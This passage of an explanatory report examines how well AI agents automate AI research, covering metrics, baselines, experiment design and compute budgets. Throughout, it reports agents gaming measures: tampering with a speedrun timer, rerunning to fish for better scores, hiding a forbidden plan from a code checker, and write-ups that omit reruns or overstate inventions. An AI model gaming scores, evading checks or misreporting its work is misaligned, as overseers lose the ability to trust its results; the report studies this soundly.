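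In another experiment, closer to real model development, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap on a simulated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it had been optimising for that audit, which covered only the ten behaviours in the study.

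### How far the measure explains the difference

Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the model alone cannot explain why one group of agents succeeded and the other failed. The obvious difference is that Anthropic's agents had a score, so they learned after each short training run whether their latest change had helped. The agents in the shadow evaluations learned from reviews that their papers were inadequate, but a review could not show them which new experiment would succeed.

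Another result from Chen and colleagues supports this explanation. They started 30 runs from human researchers' ideas and 30 from the agents' own ideas, and the two groups did about equally well. When agents can quickly test ideas against a good metric, the quality of the starting idea seems to matter less, because trial and error can make up for a weaker one.

But the standards of success also differed. Anthropic's agents had to improve a score, and could use familiar techniques to do it. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on published work. A conference reviewer looking for originality might have rejected many of these methods. And Nguyen could have called the TabPFN agent's detector a success if he had asked only whether it beat two earlier detectors on artificial data.

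The TabPFN question also had at least a partial measure, since anyone can calculate a detector's AUROC. But the agent had to assemble the collection of realistic harmful and harmless shifts it needed. Chen and colleagues had done the equivalent work for their agents. They chose behaviours that other researchers had already learned to measure and validated every benchmark before using it. Their choices mattered, because when they had agents improve only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

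The contrast suggests that much of the difference comes from who builds the measure. A cleaner test would give the same agents the TabPFN question twice, once with a finished set of test data and once without. Neither group tried this, so the difference could also have other causes, including that the shadow evaluations were longer and required a full paper.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents would have nothing to optimise for a failure that is new or too rare to have a benchmark. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title replaces "Reliably" with the narrower "Well-characterized".

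How much this limits AI research overall depends on how much of that research people can measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where people can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear and experts may disagree. They argue that alignment research contains more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research does. A developer can test whether a model has become better at mathematics, but cannot safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves. Agents might therefore advance capabilities without much skill at fuzzy tasks. But Bowkis and colleagues also point out that work that seems crisp involves many small judgments, such as which behaviours to test for. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress on measurable goals such as efficiency but doubt that it would lead to explosive progress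 overall, though their two case studies cannot settle the question.

### Messier tasks in METR's 2025 data

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR compared agents' performance over a larger set of tasks, though with much older models. It rated tasks for "messiness", giving a point for each of 16 properties that make a task less like a tidy test. METR notes that real tasks rarely have automatic scoring and often involve limited resources, changing conditions or other people.

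Agents did worse on messier tasks. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1% lower. METR's staff saw a similar pattern in the transcripts, where agents struggled to tell whether a solution was correct unless they had a test or another easy way to check. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required agents to work out a hidden mathematical function when every request for information had a cost.

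The messiness ratings don't isolate the effect of having a measure, because they combine it with other kinds of difficulty. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, so even the messiest were probably tidier than the questions in the shadow evaluations. As of 2025, agents succeeded less often on messier tasks, but their success had risen at a similar pace on messier and tidier ones, so we can't assume that the 8.1% figure holds for current models.

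### When agents game the measure

An agent can also exploit a measure by raising its score in a way that defeats the measure's purpose, which is called specification gaming. If the engineer in the hospital example scores an alarm only by how many harmful batches it catches, an alarm that never stops ringing would get a perfect score and be useless. An agent can game the hidden tests for a GitHub issue too, but a maintainer can compare the patch with the reported fault, whereas in research the measure may be the only written definition of success.

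In the CIFAR speedrun, for example, contestants train a small image classifier to a fixed accuracy in the shortest possible time. When researchers gave this task to several frontier agents in July 2026, all of them tried to change what the timer measured. The most capable agent found a real speedup, but it also gamed the timer most persistently, for instance by doing some work before the clock started. People had to take its solution apart and time it again to find out how much of the gain was real.

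Anthropic's agents also cheated occasionally, despite strict rules. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, though their monitor could have missed well-concealed cheating. In 26 of these attempts, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through random variation. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the program that checked their code. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported. The researchers' defences included a separate scoring program and a benchmark that the agents never saw, and people had to design these defences before the search began.

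In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming in the agents' logs. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's honest account of its limitations. But some of the team's collaborators thought settling early for a negative result was similar to gaming, because it let the agents finish a paper without answering the question.

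Replacing an automatic score with a human judge would not remove the problem. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train agents to win human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. An engineer who gives an agent a vague goal may receive a convincing paper with a hidden flaw, and finding the flaw could require much of the skill the engineer had hoped the agent would supply.

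## Designing experiments

Every issue-resolution task contains a small controlled experiment. SWE-bench ran each task's tests without the human fix and then with it, in the same repository, so only the fix could explain why a failing test began to pass. An agent attempting the task is given this comparison, whereas a research engineer has to design one before a training run can show anything. If the comparison is unsound, the programs still run to the end and print a result.

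### The parts of a sound experiment

Suppose an engineer suspects that a new kind of layer (one stage of a model's calculation) would improve a small language model. "The new layer helps" is a poor hypothesis, because after almost any result the engineer could point to something that improved. A better hypothesis is that after 10,000 training steps, the model with the new layer will have a validation loss (the loss on text not used in training) at least 0.03 lower than the model with the current layer. If the engineer writes this down beforehand, they can't easily present a reduction of 0.01 as a success. In the shadow evaluations, the persona agent's word counts tested a hypothesis that could hardly have failed.

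The model with the current layer is the baseline, the existing method that the new one has to beat. The comparison is fair only if the engineer takes as much care with the baseline as with the new method. Most methods have hyperparameters, settings that the engineer picks before training, such as the number of examples in a batch. A good method can easily lose to a worse one if the engineer chooses its settings less carefully.

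Any other difference between the two models could also explain the result. If the engineer adds the new layer and switches to cleaner data at the same time, a lower loss could come from either change, a problem called confounding. The simplest protection is to make one change at a time, but that can miss changes that only work well together, so engineers sometimes test changes both separately and in combination. For two changes, A and B, they train four models: one with neither change, one with A, one with B and one with both. Suppose the loss is 3.40 with neither, 3.36 with A and 3.38 with B. If the effects add up, the model with both should reach 3.34. A loss of 3.30 would mean that the changes reinforce each other, and a loss of 3.36 would mean that B adds nothing once A is there.

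Ablation studies work badly when two components do the same job. Suppose the loss is 3.40 without components A and B, and 3.34 with either or both. Removing just one of them from the complete method doesn't change the loss, so the study would make both look useless. Only a run without both shows that the model needs one of them, and an engineer has to suspect the overlap to think of adding that run.

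The engineer also needs some data that has played no part in any decision. Engineers usually divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing among variants, and a test set for one final check. The more variants they compare on the validation set, the more likely the winner is to suit the peculiarities of that set. They can detect this with the test set, but only once, because revising the method in response to the result and testing again turns the test set into a second validation set. An agent fixing a GitHub issue normally can't make this mistake, because it can't see the grading tests.

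### A false win from the learning rate

One of the most important hyperparameters is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In the simplest form of training, the update is

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient measures how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. If the learning rate is too low, the model is still far from its best when the training ends. If it is too high, each step overshoots and the loss falls slowly or not at all. The best rate lies somewhere between, and engineers usually find it by trying several.

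Suppose the engineer with the new layer has a working program whose learning rate, 0.001, came from an older project. The current layer reaches a loss of 3.33 at that rate. The new layer is unfamiliar, so the engineer tries it at four rates and gets the lowest loss, 3.28, at 0.002. The new layer appears to lower the loss by 0.05, more than the 0.03 in the hypothesis.

A colleague then asks for one more run, with the current layer at 0.002. The table shows the invented results, including that run.

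| Learning rate | Loss with current layer | Loss with new layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Not run | 3.37 |
| 0.001 | 3.33 | 3.32 |
| 0.002 | 3.28 (the added run) | 3.28 |
| 0.004 | Not run | 3.35 |

The higher learning rate accounts for the whole 0.05 improvement, and it would have improved the current layer just as much. The engineer could have suspected this from the first results, because at a learning rate of 0.001, the only one tried on both layers, they differed by just 0.01.

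One run was enough to refute the claim, but no single run could have confirmed it. If the current layer had reached only 3.31 at a learning rate of 0.002, it might still have done better at 0.0015 or 0.003. Testing both layers at the same rate could also mislead, because different methods can work best at different rates. If the new layer's best rate were 0.004 and the current layer's were 0.001, a comparison at 0.004 would favor the new layer and a comparison at 0.001 would favor the current one. A fair comparison is between each layer's best result, after the engineer has put equal effort into tuning both.

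The mistake was leaving out an experimental run, so no software test would have caught it. Tests can check that the new layer produces outputs of the right size and that the program reads the learning rate correctly, and here they would all pass. A maintainer reviewing the code would also find nothing wrong with it.

### How the starting point changes an agent's score

Anyone who tests agents on research also has to choose a baseline, and that choice can make an agent look much better or worse. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, the July 2026 test in which agents interfered with the timer, the researchers planned to start all three models from the fastest known program, which trained the image classifier in 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it, so the researchers started those two from an older program that took 2.59 seconds. An agent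 that cut the older program's time by 20%, to about 2.07 seconds, would have improved on its baseline but still been slower than the program it had failed to improve.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, took more care over the baseline in its version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss. In this version, the goal is to reach that loss in the fewest training steps. The agents started with a program whose hyperparameters people had already tuned. The contest's leaderboard lists that program at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 under Prime Intellect's own rule for accepting a result. The company used 3,290 as the baseline, so the program and the agents' methods had to meet the same standard.

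The best human claim at the time was 2,600 steps, which left 690 steps for the agents to cut. Prime Intellect reports that the successful improvements are changes to the optimizer, the part of the program that turns gradients into parameter updates. If the program had been untuned, an agent could have saved steps just by finding a better learning rate, and its score would have combined the gains from that routine tuning with those from any new method.

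In another version of the contest, which measures training time, METR started its agents from an even more demanding baseline. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes through 82 improvements. METR gave six models the 78th record, from March 2026. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. GPT-5 and the older Opus 4.1 also seemed to make gains, but careful checks showed these were random noise. The contest's maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the agents' ideas, though many were not very original.

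A gain of 1.5% is hard to compare with the volunteers' 33-fold speedup because the volunteers started with a slow program, while the agents started with one that dozens of people had already made very fast. The better agents could still find improvements. The figures don't show how the agents would have done from the 2024 program, where they could have made much larger gains with techniques that have since become well known.

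### An attempt to rediscover a published method

A stricter test of experimental design gives an agent a strong baseline and asks it to invent something better, when the testers already know that something better exists. Epoch AI ran such a test, InnovationEval, in 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to come up with a new post-training technique that matched Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It chose models that had not seen the SDPO paper and gave them no internet access. The agents had to write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up.

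Epoch AI scored the agents by the share of SDPO's improvement over the baseline that they recovered. This is like the closed gap in Anthropic's study, but with SDPO's score in place of a perfect one. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that reached 53.5 would have recovered 35%, which is the most generous figure Owen and Bye give for Sol. But Sol's method made training much slower, so comparing it with the baseline after the same number of steps gave it more computing time, which the baseline might have used to improve. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of Sol's work that followed the task's rules, the share fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 recovered none of the improvement.

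When the two agents, Fable 5 and Sol, could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and only for some of the measures, while Sol did not mention its reruns at all. Owen and Bye excluded the gains from these reruns, so their results for both agents are lower than those the agents reported. They could not tell how much of this behaviour was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

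The agents also exaggerated what they had invented. They described their new mechanisms in detail, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work that their reasoning shows they had relied on. Owen and Bye note that none of this was directly untrue. An ablation would have shown that removing the new mechanisms hardly changed the score. A reader with only the write-up would have had to repeat the experiments to find this out.

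### Knowing the idea was not enough

The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI finished the study. Both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, since they showed signs of recalling its details. Testing them could no longer show whether a model can discover the method, but could still show whether a model can make it work after seeing the idea in training.

Astra achieved the highest score in the study with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not attribute its method to earlier work, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement the method, but abandoned it after several experiments had poor results. It then presented a different change as its main innovation, though this contributed little to its score. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of these attempts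 matched the score in that paper.

Owen and Bye conclude that agents struggle both to have ideas and to carry them out. Fable 5.1's attempt shows how the two problems can combine. People had already made the idea work, so the agent's negative results must have come from how it implemented or tested the idea. An engineer who gets negative results has to decide whether the idea or the experiment is at fault, and the agent apparently blamed the idea. The agents in the shadow evaluations made a similar mistake after running tests on data that *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes as low-quality or synthetic.

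InnovationEval is only one test, built around one method, SDPO. That method is also a hard target, because Epoch AI picked a published success and most human ideas never become one. Two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. A human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might have failed too, so the low scores don't show that the agents are worse than a typical researcher. The misleading write-ups are a problem however a human team would have scored, because someone has to check the work before anyone can use it.

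### Finding the step that fails

An agent can fail Epoch AI's test because it has no good idea, its experiment is unsound, or its code is wrong, and the final score does not show which. A benchmark builder can rule out some of these causes by doing part of the work for the agent.

One way to build a research task for an agent is to take a recent paper, keep its data sets, scoring programs and baselines, and remove its main method. The baselines set the minimum the agent should achieve, and the paper's result sets a target that it might exceed. The scores are easy to interpret because the original researchers already decided how to compare methods. But this also means an agent can do well without knowing how to choose a baseline or set aside test data.

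A test that leaves more of the design to the agent gives it a model with no post-training, a fixed number of hours on one GPU and a benchmark to improve on. The agent has to find its own training data and choose its own method. It can also raise the score without improving the model in the intended way, so the test's designer has to forbid training on the test questions, changing the scoring program or submitting a different model. With these rules, the final score shows how good the trained model is, but not whether the agent knows which of its decisions helped.

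*EXP-Bench* (2025) gives an agent the research question and a high-level description of the method from an influential paper at a conference such as NeurIPS or ICLR. The agent then has to carry out the experiment. Because the original researchers published their experiment and code, a grader can compare the agent's work with theirs at each stage and see where it went wrong. This comparison is limited because an agent could choose a sound experiment that the paper did not use.

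AI companies can also observe which steps fail in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents succeeded at 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

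These are the company's own estimates, and the tasks in one group may have been harder than those in another. Still, they suggest that agents struggle with more than coming up with ideas. TechRadar lists experiment planning among the remaining weaknesses, along with research judgment, software quality and reliable results. It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to fix.

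### Trying many variants instead of designing carefully

One could argue that agents don't need to design experiments as carefully as people do. People plan because they only have time to try a few things. An agent can work through the night, so it could try hundreds of variants and keep the best without finding out why it worked. Chen and colleagues' results at Anthropic support this view, since once their agents could test ideas quickly, they did about as well with their own ideas as with human ones.

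Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, reports an even clearer success. It gave an agent 11,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 processors to find the best mixture of training data for a small vision-language model, which takes images and text. The agent's best mixture raised the model's overall score from 58.8% to 62.8%. The baseline was the best mixture the company had found in more than 200,000 GPU-hours of its own comparisons and experiments.

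Hugging Face had kept the model, training code, evaluation and computing budget the same throughout. No variant could win through a better learning rate or a longer training run, so the agent could compare hundreds or thousands of mixtures without the confusion in the learning-rate example. The search automated the choice of what to try, but people had designed the comparison before it began.

Without that preparation, testing more variants can make a bad comparison worse. If the engineer had used an agent to try the new layer at 400 learning rates instead of four, but still run the current layer only once, the new layer's best score could not have fallen, and the false win might have grown. A larger search helps only if the baseline is tuned as thoroughly, and an agent that has to beat the baseline has little reason to improve it. Random variation causes a similar problem, as the reruns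 in Epoch AI's test showed, because the best of many runs will usually score higher than a single baseline run even when the variants are no better.

The compute needed for search also grows quickly when the changes interact. Ten optional components give 1,024 combinations. If each training run takes 192 GPU-hours, trying them all takes about 197,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI's agents had enough for 15 such runs. An ablation of all ten components takes 11 runs, or 2,112 GPU-hours, and an engineer who guesses well which components overlap can choose a few combinations to add. An agent can skip this reasoning only if each test takes seconds rather than a day.

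The experiments a company needs also depend on how it plans to use the result. A company that wants a better data mixture for one model can use the winning mixture once it passes a check on held-out data. If the company wants to know whether the mixture would also help a model ten times larger, a winning score on the small model is weak evidence. It then has to design another experiment, either to find out which part of the mixture helped or to test the mixture on a larger model.

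Trying many variants is a good substitute for much of the thinking when tests need few resources, the score reflects what people want and someone has already ruled out misleading ways to raise it. It is unclear how often research meets these conditions. Successes such as Hugging Face's may give too favourable an impression, since METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased toward successes. But the Hugging Face agent also did some work that looks more like design than search. It questioned the company's earlier findings about data, ran experiments to challenge them and found flaws in the benchmarks used to score it.

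## Managing a compute budget

Suppose an engineer has 3,000 GPU-hours, the budget of each agent in InnovationEval, to find a better way to train a language model. GPU-hours spent on one idea aren't available for others, so the engineer has to decide how many ideas to try, how long to train each one and when to give up on it. An agent fixing a GitHub issue hardly faces this problem, because its tests use so little compute that it can rerun them without limiting the rest of the repair.

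### Predicting a large run from small ones

Engineers save compute with proxy runs, which are small training runs that stand in for a large one. They can shrink a run by training a smaller model, using less text or using fewer GPUs. Two prolific contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that competitors mostly experiment on a single GPU and use the full eight-GPU machine only for final tests.

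One proxy run shows how an idea performs at one size. With runs at several sizes, an engineer can fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the compute:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. A sets the size of the rest, and b sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. The formula has three unknowns, E, A and b, so the engineer needs at least three runs.

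Suppose a training method, P, reaches a loss of 3.60 with 10 GPU-hours, 3.40 with 40 and 3.24 with 160. The first fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, or 80% as much. Under the formula, each further fourfold increase lowers the loss by 80% as much as the one before. The next should lower it by 0.128, to about 3.11 at 640 GPU-hours. (The fitted values are E = 2.60, A ≈ 1.45 and b ≈ 0.16.) The three small runs use 210 GPU-hours in total, about a third of what the 640-hour run would use.

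Small errors grow when the engineer extends the curve to larger runs. If the 160-hour run had ended at 3.25 instead of 3.24, the prediction for 640 GPU-hours would be about 3.14 instead of 3.11. At 40,960 GPU-hours, it would be 2.94 instead of 2.86, so an error of 0.01 in one small run would grow to 0.08. More small runs make the fit steadier but use more of the budget.

### Successive halving

At 210 GPU-hours per fit, 3,000 GPU-hours would cover only 14 ideas. Successive halving lets an engineer consider many more. Every idea gets a small run, the engineer drops the worst, the survivors get a larger run, and so on until one is left. The name comes from dropping half of the ideas each time, but the engineer can keep any fraction. This plan keeps the best quarter:

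| Round | Ideas | GPU-hours per idea | GPU-hours in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 10 | 640 |
| 2 | 16 | 40 | 640 |
| 3 | 4 | 160 | 640 |
| 4 | 1 | 640 | 640 |

The four rounds use 2,560 of the 3,000 GPU-hours in the budget, leaving 440 for repeats. A full-size run takes 640 GPU-hours, so testing all 64 ideas at full size would take 40,960. Without the small runs, the engineer could have tried only four ideas.

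The plan leaves only 440 GPU-hours, though, and a full-size run of the baseline takes 640. Unless the engineer already has such a run, they can't fairly judge whether the winner is better than the existing method. Testing fewer ideas would free compute for better evidence about the winner. If the engineer starts with 48 ideas and keeps 12, 3 and then 1, the rounds use 2,080 GPU-hours and leave 920. Running the baseline at all four sizes uses 850 of those, which leaves only 70 for repeats.

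### When small runs pick the wrong idea

Successive halving works only if the ideas that do well in small runs also do well in large ones. Suppose another method, Q, learns faster than P at first but has less room to improve:

| GPU-hours | Loss with P | Loss with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| 40 | 3.40 | 3.41 |
| 160 | 3.24 | 3.30 |
| 640 | 3.11 | 3.21 |

If the cutoff in the first round is a loss of 3.57, Q advances and P is eliminated. Q may then win every later round and finish at 3.21, even though P would have reached 3.11. The results would not show the mistake, because P never got a second run.

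With little compute, a small model often beats a large one because it trains on more text in the same time, but with enough compute the large model overtakes it. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom METR cites, found that the biggest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. An engineer who relies on very small runs could therefore discard some of the most valuable ideas.

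The engineer could use the 440 spare GPU-hours to check the 10-hour ranking by giving 11 of the rejected ideas a 40-hour run each. If several of them beat ideas that survived, the ranking is a poor guide, and it would have been better to start with fewer ideas and larger runs. An engineer who understands why P starts slowly could also let it through despite its score.

Stopping a long run early saves compute but can make a good idea look bad, because engineers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, and the loss often falls quickly then. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Codex sometimes stopped runs too soon.

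### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of how well agents use a compute budget, because people have worked on the same problem for two years and their results are public. In the main track, contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text. They may change the architecture, optimizer, hyperparameters and low-level code, and the fastest program holds the record. A second track starts from a model with 350 million parameters and targets a loss of 2.92. A third, which Prime Intellect's agents entered, counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings.

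By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records in the main track, and the fastest program took 1.43 minutes. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques multiplied that speed by 3.0, and newly invented ones multiplied it by another 1.6. METR later estimated that a borrowed change takes about two hours of work for each 1% of speedup, and an original one takes about eight times as long.

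The speedrun's most famous invention is Muon, an optimizer that first appeared in the third record. Developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the speedrun model. So a small-scale result can carry over to larger models, but METR thinks tricks that only suit small models probably won't.

The contest tests budgeting only lightly because each run is so short. A run takes 1.43 minutes on eight GPUs, or about 0.19 GPU-hours, so 3,000 GPU-hours would cover more than 15,000 runs. Contestants also don't have to predict the result of a larger run, since they are judged on the small one.

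### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR used the main track to compare what agents and people achieve for the same money. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement, with the agent ahead on smaller budgets and behind on larger ones. This assumes that agents' gains fade faster than people's as spending grows, as they had in earlier tests. An agent whose gains didn't fade faster would have no horizon. METR notes that if agents had no horizon across AI research, many definitions would count the research as automated.

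To estimate the human cost, METR asked the two contestants about six of their records. They had spent about 24 hours on each, and together the six made training 9.8% faster. METR also had a language model use the code and discussions to estimate the work behind every record. Its estimates for the six records were about 37% too low, so METR scaled up its estimates for all the records. Using both methods, METR estimated about 16 hours per 1% of speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. If *g*(*x*) is an agent's percentage speedup after it has spent *x* dollars, the agent's horizon is the point where *g*(*x*) = *x* / 2,500.

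METR then compared this cost with the results of the six agents that it started from the 78th record. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model use and GPU time combined, with 32 GPUs available. METR checked claimed gains by re-running the solutions at least 40 times.

The horizons for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were $0, since neither had made any real progress. The other four ranged from $600 to $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Opus 4.8 the highest. At $3,300, Opus 4.8 had made the program about 1.3% faster, the same as a person would for that money. By the end of its run, it had reached only about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work would buy about 4% at METR's rate. METR describes the newer agents' gains as roughly logarithmic, meaning each doubling of spending bought a similar improvement. By contrast, the cost of another 1% from people had stayed about the same for more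 than a year.

### What the money bought

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its program, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. Opus 4.8 tested dozens of settings after its last useful change. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

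People divided their resources very differently. The two contestants had each spent $3,000–4,000 on GPUs and had set 25 records between them. That is about $300 per record, compared with about $3,600 for 24 hours of work. One of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. For one record, a contestant spent about 20 hours studying the validation data and the model's behaviour, and then only three to five hours tuning the change on a GPU. For another, a contestant tried about 30 ideas over three days, and the one that worked made training 3.1% faster.

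METR left GPU costs out of the human figure but included them in the agents' spending. This makes the agents look only slightly worse, because GPU time, at $300 per record, would raise the human cost by less than a tenth. The agents' heavy GPU use affects the comparison more. METR calls its own scaffold inefficient because it gave each agent continuous access to all 32 GPUs. It expects a better scaffold to achieve the same gains for less money, but probably not to raise the final speedup.

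### How far to trust the horizon

The human cost is the weakest part of the calculation. METR recalculated the horizons of the two best agents under different assumptions about it:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest cost, both horizons are close to zero and GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead. At the highest cost, Opus 4.8's horizon exceeds what any agent was allowed to spend. METR thinks $2,500 is more likely to be too low than too high. It leaves out another 500 hours that one contestant estimated he had spent over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them. Divided among his 18 records, that time would add about 28 hours to each and more than double the cost.

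METR also assumed that progress is regular. From the 19th record to the 82nd, no single change had cut the training time by more than 8%, and the work needed for another 1% had stayed stable. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) then reported a single change that cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The method gives the model hints based on short sequences of tokens, and Brunborg describes the gain as larger than all earlier improvements since 2025 combined. If contestants can occasionally find improvements of this size, assuming a fixed amount of work per 1% is a poor way to predict how much a larger human budget would reduce the training time. METR had warned that its method works less well when progress comes in jumps, and it doubted that the stable rate would continue. It is also unclear whether the hints would help a much larger model.

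Other choices may have lowered the agents' scores. The 78th record already included some improvements that agents had found, which left fewer easy ones. As The Decoder points out, METR also did not test the newest models, such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. In the step-counting track, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists Fable 5 at 3,010 steps after 24 hours and Opus 4.8 at 3,180. Newer models could therefore well have longer horizons.

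The horizon also covers only agents working alone. A company could use an agent for the first, cheap gains, then switch to people once another dollar spent on the agent would bring less improvement than a dollar spent on people. In METR's example, the resulting cost saving is much smaller than the horizon. People working alongside agents might do better than either alone, but METR notes that its earlier research found cases where people with AI help did worse than those without it.

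### Several short attempts or a few long ones

An engineer also has to decide whether to keep working on one attempt or start again. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) compared four 6-hour runs with two 12-hour runs, for a total of 24 hours per task either way. Each of its 48 tasks gives an agent a published paper, the paper's code and data, and one H100 GPU. The agent succeeds if it beats the paper's result.

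They tested two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with two scaffolds. Modular, adapted from METR's work, is a fairly standard setup in which the model chooses actions and reads the results. Their own scaffold, ARG, organises the work as a search. It keeps several partial solutions, develops the promising ones, returns to earlier versions when an approach fails and analyses failures before trying again. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

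| Result for GPT-5 | Four 6-hour runs | Two 12-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs with Modular | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| Successful runs with ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% |
| Tasks with at least one success with ARG | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| Average time used per run with ARG | 2.4 hours | 3.4 hours |

With ARG, a single long run was more likely to succeed than a single short one, but four short runs solved slightly more tasks, 30 instead of 27. Restarts help when a failure is partly bad luck. If GPT-5 had had a 33.9% chance on every task, four independent attempts would have solved about 81% of them. They actually solved 62.5%, because some tasks were much harder than others and the agent tended to fail at those every time. Another attempt of the same kind at the hardest tasks would probably have failed too.

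The two plans offered equal time, but the agents used different amounts of it. On average, GPT-5 with ARG used about 9.6 of the 24 hours in four short runs and 6.8 in two long ones. Moukpe and colleagues point out that these averages can't show whether an agent finished efficiently or gave up too soon. Claude Sonnet 4 seems more likely to have given up. With ARG and 12 hours available, it stopped after 0.8 hours on average and succeeded in only 19.8% of runs, compared with 22.9% with Modular.

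The ARG scaffold more than tripled GPT-5's success rate under both time plans, a much larger effect than changing the division of time had. But Moukpe and colleagues were testing their own scaffold, and they ran no ablation, so we can't tell which part of it helped. They also counted any improvement over the published number as a success, however small, so some successes may be random variation.

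An agent can also use extra time to cheat. The team's checks flagged specification gaming in 33.3% of Claude's 6-hour runs and 47.9% of its 12-hour runs with Modular, and in none with ARG. The results don't show that the extra time caused the increase, but they are a reason to check how an agent uses a larger budget before counting its score.

### How much better instructions could help

Some poor budgeting looks easy to fix. Successive halving, for example, is mechanical enough that a scaffold could carry it out without any judgment from the model. METR's scaffold already included a similar instruction to explore ideas with a few runs and confirm the promising ones with eight. It also pushed agents to continue, because they often declared themselves finished before they had tried very hard. In an earlier version, each agent had one eight-GPU machine and spent much of its time waiting. Giving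 agents four machines and tools for running experiments in parallel let them spend their model budget about twice as fast, and METR had the impression that their experiments became slightly more ambitious.

A scaffold can also make an agent return to an idea it abandoned. The agents in the shadow evaluations left more than half of their API budgets unspent. A rule against finishing early might have made them spend more, but it would not have given them a better idea to spend the money on. METR's agents ran into the same limit. They kept spending, but mostly on small variations of what they already had. ARG's results with Claude suggest that a scaffold that helps one model may do little for another.

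Knowing when to distrust a small run seems to be the hardest judgment to put into instructions. A scaffold can apply a rule such as "keep the best quarter", but someone has to notice that P is worth another try. Neither METR nor Moukpe and colleagues tested this skill. METR's agents worked directly on the program being scored, and Moukpe and colleagues excluded any paper whose training would take more than 24 hours, so in both cases an agent could measure the final result itself. At an AI company, METR notes, the real effect of a new training method may not be visible until the company has spent millions of dollars on compute. An agent that chose the wrong idea from its small runs would then make a far more expensive mistake than any of these tests could record.

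## Debugging training runs

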